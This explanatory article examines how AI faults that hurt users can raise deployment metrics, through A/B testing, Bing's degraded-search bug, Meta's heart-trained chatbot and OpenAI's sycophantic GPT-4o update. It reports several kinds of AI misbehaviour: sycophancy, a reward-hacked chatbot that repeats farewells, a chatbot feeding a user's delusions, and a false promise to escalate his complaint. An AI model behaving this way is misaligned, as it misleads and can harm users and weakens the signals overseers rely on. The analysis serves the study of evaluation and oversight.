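# AI misbehaviour that deployment metrics register as success

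## How deployed AI is corrected, and why some faults escape

Post-deployment correction means finding and repairing faults in an AI system after its release. The people who do this can read only a small fraction of what a chatbot writes to its users, so they rely mostly on deployment metrics, which are figures computed from the system's use, such as ratings, return visits, revenue and tasks completed. Most faults annoy users, who then click thumbs-down, complain or leave. This lowers the metrics and prompts someone to investigate.

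A metric-positive failure is a fault that makes users or others worse off while raising the metrics by which the company judges the system. For example, a chatbot that praises weak work can earn better ratings than one that points out the mistakes. A search engine with worse results can get more searches because people have to try again. Kohavi et al. (2012) described a bug in Microsoft's Bing that had this effect. A company that relies on these metrics may see no reason to repair such a fault.

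### How an ordinary fault gets repaired

Correction normally runs in a loop:

1. A fault changes some signal that reaches the developer, such as ratings, error counts or complaints.
2. Someone notices.
3. Engineers trace the change to its cause.
4. They write a repair.
5. They test the repair, and release it if the test goes well.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company corrected three bad changes to its programming assistant in the spring of 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the assistant's default amount of reasoning because long thinking had made the screen appear frozen. Users said the tool felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. On March 26, it shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug caused the reasoning to be cleared again on every later turn,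 so the assistant kept losing the record of why it had done things. Engineers fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, they added an instruction to keep answers short. It turned out to lower the score on one coding evaluation by 3%, and they removed it on April 20.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The memory bug had passed human and automated code review. The investigation kept going because users disliked the results and said so, some of them with examples that engineers could reproduce. If the same bugs had pleased users, it is hard to see what would have prompted an investigation.

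### A/B tests and the rule for releasing a change

The test at the end of the loop is usually an A/B test. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes it as a contest between the current version, called the champion, and a changed version, called the challenger. The company randomly assigns users to the two versions and compares the metrics for each. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond statistical noise can be attributed to the change.

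Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 of these experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Many companies choose an overall evaluation criterion, a metric or combination of metrics they use to decide whether to release a tested change. Chatbot makers work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives a candidate model to a small number of ChatGPT users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

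The simplest release rule is "ship if the measured change is positive". Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, analyse this rule at Netflix, though they add that companies more often demand a statistically significant gain. Let *S* be the metric in the test and *Y* the thing the company really cares about, such as whether subscribers stay for years. If the true effects of proposed changes scatter around zero in a bell curve, the average benefit of following the rule is proportional to

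$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{effect on } S,\ \text{effect on } Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\text{effect on } S) + \text{noise}}}$$

where the noise shrinks as more users take part. Nothing in the algebra depends on what *Y* is, so it can just as well stand for the welfare of users. The rule then does good on average so long as the changes that raise the metric mostly help people too. That is a statement about averages, and any single harmful change that raises *S* still goes out. Bigger experiments don't help with this, since they only reduce the noise.

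Crossing the metric with the welfare of users gives four cases.

| | Users better off | Users worse off |
|---|---|---|
| **Metric goes up** | Search pages load faster and people search more. The company ships the change. | A chatbot praises a flawed business plan and the user clicks thumbs-up. The company ships the change. |
| **Metric goes down** | An app stops sending pointless notifications and people open it less. The company drops the change. | An update makes an app crash and people give up on it. The company drops the change. |

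A metric-positive failure looks like an improvement in the metrics, and its repair usually looks like a setback. In *A Dirty Dozen*, a catalogue of misread experiments at Microsoft, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) warn against both deploying a change that only looks positive and dropping one that only looks negative. They measure the damage in lost business. But a failure can harm users without costing the company anything, and then even a company that reads its metrics correctly has no financial reason to look further.

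### Where the loop breaks

Correction fails at the first step because monitoring mostly looks for things getting worse, so these faults trigger no alert. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, uses the title term for failures during which every metric looks normal, and classes 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent. The percentage is rough because it rests on one independent researcher's classification of a small sample. Metric-positive failures are harder to correct than the incidents Bajaj counts, because the figures improve and the team behind the change has reason to see it as a success.

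Some companies also set alarms for results that look too good. When a Bing engineer tested a new layout for advertisement headlines in 2012, revenue rose enough to trigger an alert. Earlier alerts had caught real mistakes, such as software logging revenue twice. This time, staff looked for a bug, repeated the experiment and found nothing wrong. The layout had raised revenue by 12% without worsening the main measures of user experience. Kohavi and Thomke recommend this kind of suspicion, citing Twyman's law, which holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong.

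Suspicion of unusually good results catches big jumps, but most changes move engagement by less than 1%, so a harmful change that adds half a per cent would look like an ordinary improvement. The follow-up checks also test whether the measured gain is real. In a metric-positive failure it is, because people did click thumbs-up more often, and repeating the experiment would confirm it.

Suppose someone spots the fault anyway, perhaps by reading transcripts. The loop can still break at the end, when the repair goes into its own A/B test. Kohavi argued on Lenny's Podcast's *The ultimate guide to A/B testing* (2023) that every code change belongs in an experiment, since even small bug fixes can have surprising effects. That is sensible engineering in general (Bing exempts some low-risk fixes). Here is what it does to the repair of a flattering chatbot, with invented numbers:

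| Version (all figures invented) | Answers rated thumbs-up | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 80% |
| Flattering update | 63% | 74% |
| Repair | 61% | 85% |

The company measures only the ratings. The update beats the original by three points, so the company releases it. Later an engineer builds a repair that is better than the original in both columns. But the company now compares the repair with the flattering update, and drops it because it rates two points lower.

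Real repairs do go through this dip. Sigerson and colleagues recount that when Facebook cut its notifications down to the relevant ones, time spent fell at first and was higher than in the comparison group only after a year. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. A team that stopped at that point and followed the simple rule would have discarded the improvement.

The workshop's participants mostly thought such reversals were rare, except with changes to content quality, pricing, and games that pressure players to spend. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months. Short experiments therefore seem to be a decent guide to a company's own later figures, although the participants admitted that systematic public evidence is scarce. The Netflix comparison doesn't show whether users benefited, because it uses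 business metrics at both points. A change that harmed people but kept them subscribed would never show up as a reversal.

*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show how an initial gain in users can become a loss. In the model, a change greatly improves recommendations for one group of users and slightly worsens them for another. The number of users rises for two periods, then declines to a permanently lower level. The experiment measures only one period, but the small losses in retention compound over all later periods.

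As a defence, companies use guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set tolerance, however much it improves other metrics. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses them. In its example, a team wants people to play more minutes of music, uses minutes of podcasts as the guardrail, and also tracks the share of users whose app crashes. Guardrails protect only against harms that somebody has already chosen to measure, so the ones in this example would not detect that people regretted spending an evening on the music.

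*AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents judge the A/B tests of recommendation software. If a change breaches a guardrail, it goes to human reviewers, who can still approve it if the gain is large enough to justify the damage. That is reasonable for ordinary trade-offs but awkward for a metric-positive failure, because the fault itself produces the gain.

### When the metric becomes a training target

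Developers use these metrics not only to decide which version to release but also in training, which can also introduce faults. A chatbot starts as a model that predicts text. Developers train it first on examples of good answers, then with reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's account, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The company combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the finished model.

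People cannot score every response, so a reward signal often comes from a preference model, a second model trained to predict which response people would prefer. Developers collect human choices between pairs of responses and fit a score *r* to each response, so that the chance of someone preferring A to B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A leads by two points, it is about 88%.

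The scores reflect whatever people reward. One result is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model had this problem. Another result is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without achieving its purpose.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta report a mild case in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a response, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in whether predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version got 9.7% more hearts than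 the version trained without them, and the 0.3 version got 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

The version of the chatbot trained most heavily to earn hearts from users also developed a habit of saying goodbye. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The training therefore favoured farewells, and in some conversations the chatbot repeated them turn after turn while the user was still typing.

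The helpfulness score is a model's prediction of what annotators would say, so the 16% is not direct proof that users were worse off. Still, a company that tracked only hearts would have picked the heaviest version, and removing the goodbyes might well have reduced the number of hearts. Han and colleagues caught the problem because they also tracked other scores and read the conversations, and they judged the middle version the better balance.

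The general principle is Goodhart's law, which states that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed an early form of it in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. Before AI was trained to earn hearts, they were a fair sign of satisfaction, and users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. Training then produced behaviour that earned hearts but had little to do with satisfaction. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates a weak form of the law, in which pushing harder on the measure eventually stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, in which it makes things worse. The strong form occurs when the highest scores come mostly from large errors in the measure and rarely from real quality.

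### Ratings, engagement and task completion

The faults a company misses depend on which metric it watches. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) distinguishes between users liking an answer in the moment, spending time in the product, returning to it, and leaving with their task done.

Ratings record what users think at the time. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) notes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can collect plentiful but shallow feedback. Users can only mark down the errors they notice, and a thumbs-up for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer.

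Engagement covers time spent, messages sent and return visits, and it is hard to say whether a rise or a fall is good. OpenAI writes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. People return both to things that help them and to things they find hard to leave, and a count of visits doesn't separate the two.

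Task completion, the metric that seems closest to what users want, is usually measured from telemetry, the records a product automatically sends its maker about how people use it and what happened. These records can contain false successes, which are tasks logged as completed although their purpose was not achieved. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that clicks, retention and task completion show whether a system meets the goals of the company deploying it, but not whether it helps users with their own, such as checking its output. Users who cannot check the output may simply accept it, which also raises the ratings.

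## A Bing search fault that raised queries and revenue

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once ran an experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's senior executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise them. The bug helped with both. Revenue grew faster than queries, so each search brought in roughly 18% more.

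The bug made Bing's ordinary results, the "ten blue links", worse. Users who didn't find what they wanted rephrased their searches, and Bing counted each attempt as another query. The advertisements looked more relevant by comparison, so people clicked on them more and Bing earned more. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if Bing were guided by these short-term figures, it should make its results worse on purpose. They compare the bug's effect to that of a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

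### Which part of the query count should rise

Bing's share of searches is its own queries divided by those of all search engines. The company can easily count its own, so Kohavi and colleagues split that number into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity.

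The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. A better search engine should raise sessions per user, because people who find what they want come back, and lower queries per session, because they find it on the first attempt. Fewer queries per session is a good sign only if people are finishing what they came to do, since people who give up also type fewer queries.

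Some invented numbers show how the total can mislead:

| Version (all figures invented) | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Bug, first month | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Bug, some months later | 1,000 | 8 | 2.2 | 17,600 |
| Better results | 1,000 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 18,900 |

In the first month, the bug raises total queries by 10%, entirely by increasing the factor that should fall. Sessions per user would have to drop by more than 9% before total queries fell below their starting point. The better search engine in the last row answers people faster and they return more often, but its total queries fall by 5.5%. A company that judged changes by total queries would therefore ship the bug and reject the better engine.

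Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its overall evaluation criterion. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks, such as looking up a train time, but couldn't reliably tell where one task ended and the next began. Revenue gains still counted as long as the change didn't reduce engagement measures such as sessions per user. In 2013 Bing described an experiment with extra links that raised revenue but worsened the user measures, probably because the links took up space. The team showed fewer advertisements to make room, and the change still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year with a neutral effect on users.

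Sessions per user is a harder thing to measure than clicks or revenue, though. The uncertainty in a measured percentage change is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation} / \text{mean}}{\sqrt{\text{number of users}}}$$

To detect a small loss of sessions, a team has to put more people into the experiment each day, because running it for longer does little to make the estimate more precise. A longer experiment includes more users, which normally reduces the uncertainty, but the gap between people who search constantly and people who search once or twice also widens faster than the average rises. At Bing, this cancelled nearly all the benefit of the extra users over 31 days.

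In 2019 Ben Gomes, then head of Google Search, wrote that Google too could easily raise queries in ways that were bad for users, such as by turning off spelling correction. He later testified that Google would never do such things, according to Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was too involved with ads*. The company then created a metric based on groups of queries, which is closer to the count of tasks that Kohavi and colleagues wanted.

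### When Bing made its results worse on purpose

Bing's alarms are meant to catch results like a 30% jump in revenue. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a book chapter on online experiments, they have caught pages where only the advertisements loaded. They could miss a milder fault, and a deliberate experiment at Bing gives an idea of what one looks like.

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports an experiment on 2.2 million users over 47 days in early 2011. About half of them got results from an older, weaker ranking algorithm. On the first day these users typed over 2% more queries per session than the others, and the difference stayed at about 1% for the first two weeks.

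Even sessions per user, the measure Bing trusted, rose for the first three days. It then fell, but the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Song and colleagues advise teams not to treat early gains as success and to run such experiments for at least two weeks.

Users with the worse algorithm were active on an average of 4.500 days, against 4.515 for the rest, a difference of 0.3%. The loss was small partly because most people look only at the top three results, which had not changed for many queries. If these users' sessions fell by about the same proportion, they were still producing more queries in total during the first two weeks, and a company counting only queries would have seen a gain.

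To measure the effect on people who had seen bad results, Song and colleagues picked about 450 queries whose results were badly damaged and followed roughly 5,000 users in each group who first typed one of them after the third week. In the group with the worse algorithm, sessions fell by about 5% within days and by 20% at the worst point. Queries rose for about a week as people tried again, then fell below the comparison group's level.

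These users also began to enter easier queries. The share that were simple requests for a known site, such as "facebook", rose from about 40% before they saw the bad results to 64% by day 40. Their click-through rate, the share of queries that lead to a click, dropped in the first week and then returned to about the same level as the comparison group's, because easy queries nearly always produce a click. An engineer who watched only that rate might have concluded that the problem had gone away, when users had stopped trusting Bing with difficult queries.

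Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds. This success rate fell as soon as the ranking got worse. It measures whether people found something useful, so failed attempts can't inflate it as they inflate a count of queries.

The effects of a bad experience can also outlast the fault. Kohavi and colleagues describe a 47-day experiment at Bing, quite possibly the same one. The two groups still differed in sessions per user for about three weeks after it ended. In another case, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and their behaviour had not fully returned to normal three months later.

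Amazon took longer to correct a similar mistake. A former employee recalled that pop-up advertisements won their A/B tests and stayed on the site for months. The company removed them only after staff showed that they were hurting revenue and customers' happiness in the long run.

### How often long-run effects differ from short-run ones

The Bing and Amazon cases suggest some hope for catching failures that metrics register as success. Bad results and pop-ups eventually hurt the company, so even a firm that cared only about its own future could find such faults by waiting and measuring. How much this helps depends on how often changes that look good at first look bad later, and on what the firm measures later.

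The broadest evidence comes from a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues wrote up in August 2026. Its participants mostly thought such reversals were rare. They came from 15 platforms and 4 universities and spent eight hours revising propositions that the organisers had drafted. They could draw on experiments that companies never publish, but many work for the companies whose methods they were assessing. They also agreed that published work probably overstates how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper.

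The strongest quantitative evidence for this view comes from Netflix, where decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months of data 95% of the time. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of data from 1,098 test versions of the company's personalisation algorithms to predict their results over 63 days. They then checked whether the predicted and actual results led to the same verdict: significantly better, significantly worse or neither. Had Netflix relied on the predictions, it would not have launched any version that was significantly worse over 63 days.

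The 95% agreement is only partly reassuring, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant in either direction, so much of the agreement consists of both methods finding no significant effect. The two-week method picked out 65% of the versions that deserved a launch on the 63-day figures, and 79% of the versions it would have launched deserved it. Some agreement is also automatic, because the 63-day result is an average that includes the 14 days used to predict it. Two months may be too short for a loss of subscribers' trust to show up.

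Sigerson and colleagues' workshop paper also cites a finding from Microsoft. Kohavi and colleagues looked for experiments in which novelty or primacy effects had turned a significant gain into a significant loss, or the reverse, and couldn't find one. The workshop paper leaves out their qualifier, "due to these effects". Novelty effects occur when people try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, and primacy effects occur when a change slows people down until they get used to it. Users slowly losing confidence in a search engine is a different process, which Kohavi and colleagues expect to turn an early gain into a loss.

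The evidence also has a gap. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually end routine experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad. Experiments that run long enough to reveal a reversal therefore tend to involve milder changes, and rarely include anything like the bug that raised revenue by 30%.

The participants named changes to content quality or relevance as one exception, a category that covers Bing's degraded ranking as well as long experiments at Facebook and YouTube. Most of the thousands of changes a platform tests do not make the product worse in a way that people take time to notice, so a low rate of reversals across all of them is weak evidence about the rate among those that do.

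Looking at long-term results does help with faults of this sort. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar conclusion about social platforms from an earlier workshop with 18 participants. It says that most platforms give weight to measures of an item's quality when ranking content, even when this reduces clicks and viewing time in the short run. Participants generally believed that many of these measures significantly increase the number of users who stay. In those cases, a company that looks far enough ahead has a commercial reason to do what its users would want.

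But if early and late effects usually have the same sign, a harmful change that raises a metric in its first two weeks will usually keep raising it, so the change will still look like an improvement in a longer experiment. Long-run figures therefore help detect faults that drive people away, but not faults that people continue to like.

Sessions per user works relatively well as a measure of search quality because users can often tell when results are useless and can easily switch to another search engine. Someone whose chatbot praises a bad business plan may notice nothing wrong and come back more often. Those extra visits would increase sessions per user, the factor in Bing's formula that is supposed to rise, so the flattery would count as an improvement even by Bing's carefully chosen criterion, and might still do so after two years.

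Several social media platforms told the workshop that they had kept some users for months or years on feeds sorted mainly by time. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent substantially less time on the platform, and were less likely to keep using it, than people whose feeds were ranked by predicted engagement. Even a lasting gain in retention like this doesn't show whether the ranked feeds were better or just harder to stop using. Platforms can also ask users directly. Changes to ranking can alter how many users report a particular experience, such as harassment, but they seldom shift overall satisfaction or well-being by enough for a typical experiment to detect.

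## The GPT-4o update that won its user tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too much. Users in the A/B test had preferred it. OpenAI published a post-mortem on May 2. Near the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) described the episode in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous.

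OpenAI started as a research organisation, and for years its staff judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. Nick Turley, who joined in 2022 and later became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues asked why that mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

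### A new reward signal

GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch in May 2024. Each combined many small training changes that engineers had tested separately. The April update included changes to the use of feedback, the chatbot's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The post-mortem explains more specifically that a primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its influence. The post-mortem doesn't identify that signal or give any weights, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer three points below a frank one, and two separate changes to training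 each favour the flattering answer by two points. Either change alone would leave the frank answer ahead, but both together would put the flattering answer ahead by one point.

| Training setup (all figures invented) | Flattering answer's lead over the frank one |
|---|---|
| Primary signal only | −3 |
| Primary signal and thumbs signal | −1 |
| Primary signal and another change | −1 |
| Primary signal and both changes | +1 |

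Training still favours the frank answer with either change alone, but favours flattery when both are in place. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the balance towards flattery. A real model would probably have become slightly more flattering with each change, though too slightly to worry anyone.

The thumbs signal was a reasonable idea, since OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tended to reward agreement. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update concluded that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI also saw cases where the chatbot's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

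### HH and the testers who doubted it

Engineers built many candidate versions of the April update and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They gave these to some users in an A/B test, and a version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The second result, on return visits, is more troubling. Thumbs-up clicks are an obviously shallow measure, but return visits resemble sessions per user, a metric Bing adopted because bad search results drive people away. The worse model scored higher on both measures.

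OpenAI also ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company measured invented facts and deception too, but mainly to track progress over time. Its launch process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI's own Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy.

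The remaining check was what OpenAI informally calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it comes across. Members of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off and found it too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish in its praise.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the employees' account makes the decision to release the update harder to excuse.

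OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few experts. It released HH because the users who tried it had liked it, and it now says that was the wrong decision. The choice was understandable, because expert testers can dislike a change that is good for most people, and a company that always deferred to them would lose some improvements. The testers also had no figure to set against the A/B test, because nobody had built a measure of what bothered them.

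### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late March | Released GG, the version before HH |
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing HH |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished the release. Chief executive Sam Altman announced better intelligence and personality |
| Sunday, April 27 | Decided to withdraw HH, and late that night changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
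| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring GG, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | Published the post-mortem |

The system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives with each conversation. Engineers can change it quickly, which made it useful as a stopgap, but it affects a model's answers less than training does.

Users immediately complained in public that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and that the problem was clear by Sunday. Neither the post-mortem nor the Times investigation mentions any drop in ratings or return visits.

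The A/B test did not predict this reaction. OpenAI's explanation is that the test lacked signals that could show sycophancy in enough detail. Averaging may also have hidden the reaction, because a furious user counts no more than a mildly pleased one, so a small group that hates a change barely affects the result. In addition, people in a small test see only their own conversations and may take the praise at face value. Once everyone had HH, users could compare screenshots and notice that the chatbot praised everybody's ideas.

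OpenAI decided to reverse the update only three days after the release began. But this quick correction depended on the flattery being ridiculous enough for people to mock. A milder version could have kept the same advantage in the A/B test without being mocked.

### The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic

The rollback restored GG, the March update, which had the same fault to a lesser degree. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates, including GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding. The company adjusted the system prompt, and GPT-4o remained the default until August 7. The three-day correction therefore removed only the most recent increase in flattery, and the rest lasted more than three months longer.

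A sign of trouble appeared before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These users weren't complaining, and would presumably have rated ChatGPT highly in a satisfaction survey.

OpenAI couldn't tell how common such conversations were because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search chats for signs of self-harm or mental distress. The Times found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. This count includes only the cases reporters could find and has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these crises a less flattering model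 would have prevented.

The best-documented case began in May, after the rollback. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT persuaded a Canadian man, Allan Brooks, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages to Brooks. Adler told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) capable of detecting the excessive validation, but that nothing connected their output to the rest of its safety work.

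Brooks also tried to report the problem. ChatGPT promised to escalate the conversation inside OpenAI, which it could not do. When Brooks wrote to the company's support staff and described the psychological harm, most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, with advice on personalisation settings. OpenAI had reacted within a weekend in April, when crowds of people publicly mocked the chatbot, but a much more serious complaint from one user, with detailed evidence, had no such effect.

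Meanwhile, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 people and followed another 981 who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it does make heavy use a poor sign that someone is doing well.

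### GPT-5 and the complaints that it was cold

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to change how it approves new models. It would treat personality, reliability, deception and invented facts as possible reasons to block a launch, and would act on rough measurements or staff impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The company's first statement had also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in training.

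Of these promises, the power to block a launch does the most to solve the problem, because reviewers can stop a flattering model from being released even when its figures are good, instead of waiting for users to tire of it.

The larger fix came with GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, the company took conversations typical of real use and scored the model's responses for sycophancy. It then used the score as a reward signal to train the model to be less sycophantic.

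OpenAI then compared the main GPT-5 chat model with the latest GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5. OpenAI also checked a random sample of responses from early A/B tests with real users, and found sycophancy 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. The second result is stronger evidence because it comes from ordinary conversations. But if OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, both results could overstate the progress, since a model can learn to avoid the flattery a grader detects and continue with subtler kinds. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, agreed that the model's sycophancy had changed but thought it "still isn't great".

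In October, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and giving advice suited to a particular condition, but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. That month OpenAI also updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that responses falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations had dropped by 65–80%.

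In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. At 800 million weekly users, those shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

Many users disliked the change, saying that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after the protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality.

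Also in October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four of them told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the message said OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo listed goals, including raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

The memo is the clearest sign in this case that a repair can look like a loss. OpenAI still kept the repair, leaving GPT-5 as the default and trying to make it more likeable. That could be a good change, since a chatbot can be warm without praising bad ideas, and people who found GPT-5 curt or preachy may have been right to complain. But daily use would rise whether the company restored only the warmth or some of the flattery too, so it would need a separate measure of sycophancy to tell which it had done.

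### What OpenAI means by healthy engagement

OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement". In August 2025, it wrote that its goals match those of its users, because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more for them and will keep subscribing. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same for five minutes a day as for five hours, and longer sessions cost OpenAI more to run. OpenAI therefore has less reason to prolong conversations than a company that earns money from each minute of attention.

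Some of OpenAI's decisions fit this account. It began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions, which are likely to reduce the time people spend using ChatGPT. It planned for ChatGPT to help users think through personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, without telling them what to do. It also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency.

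The weak point is OpenAI's use of return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some of the people who came to serious harm in 2025 returned every day and stayed for many hours. A measure of time spent might have marked them as unusual, but a count of daily returns would have recorded them as satisfied customers. OpenAI also proposes asking whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That is a much better test, but staff can apply it only by reading what the chatbot writes.

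### GPT-4o's retirement and the newer safety tests

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for. Feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The 0.1% figure understates demand, because free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August 2025.

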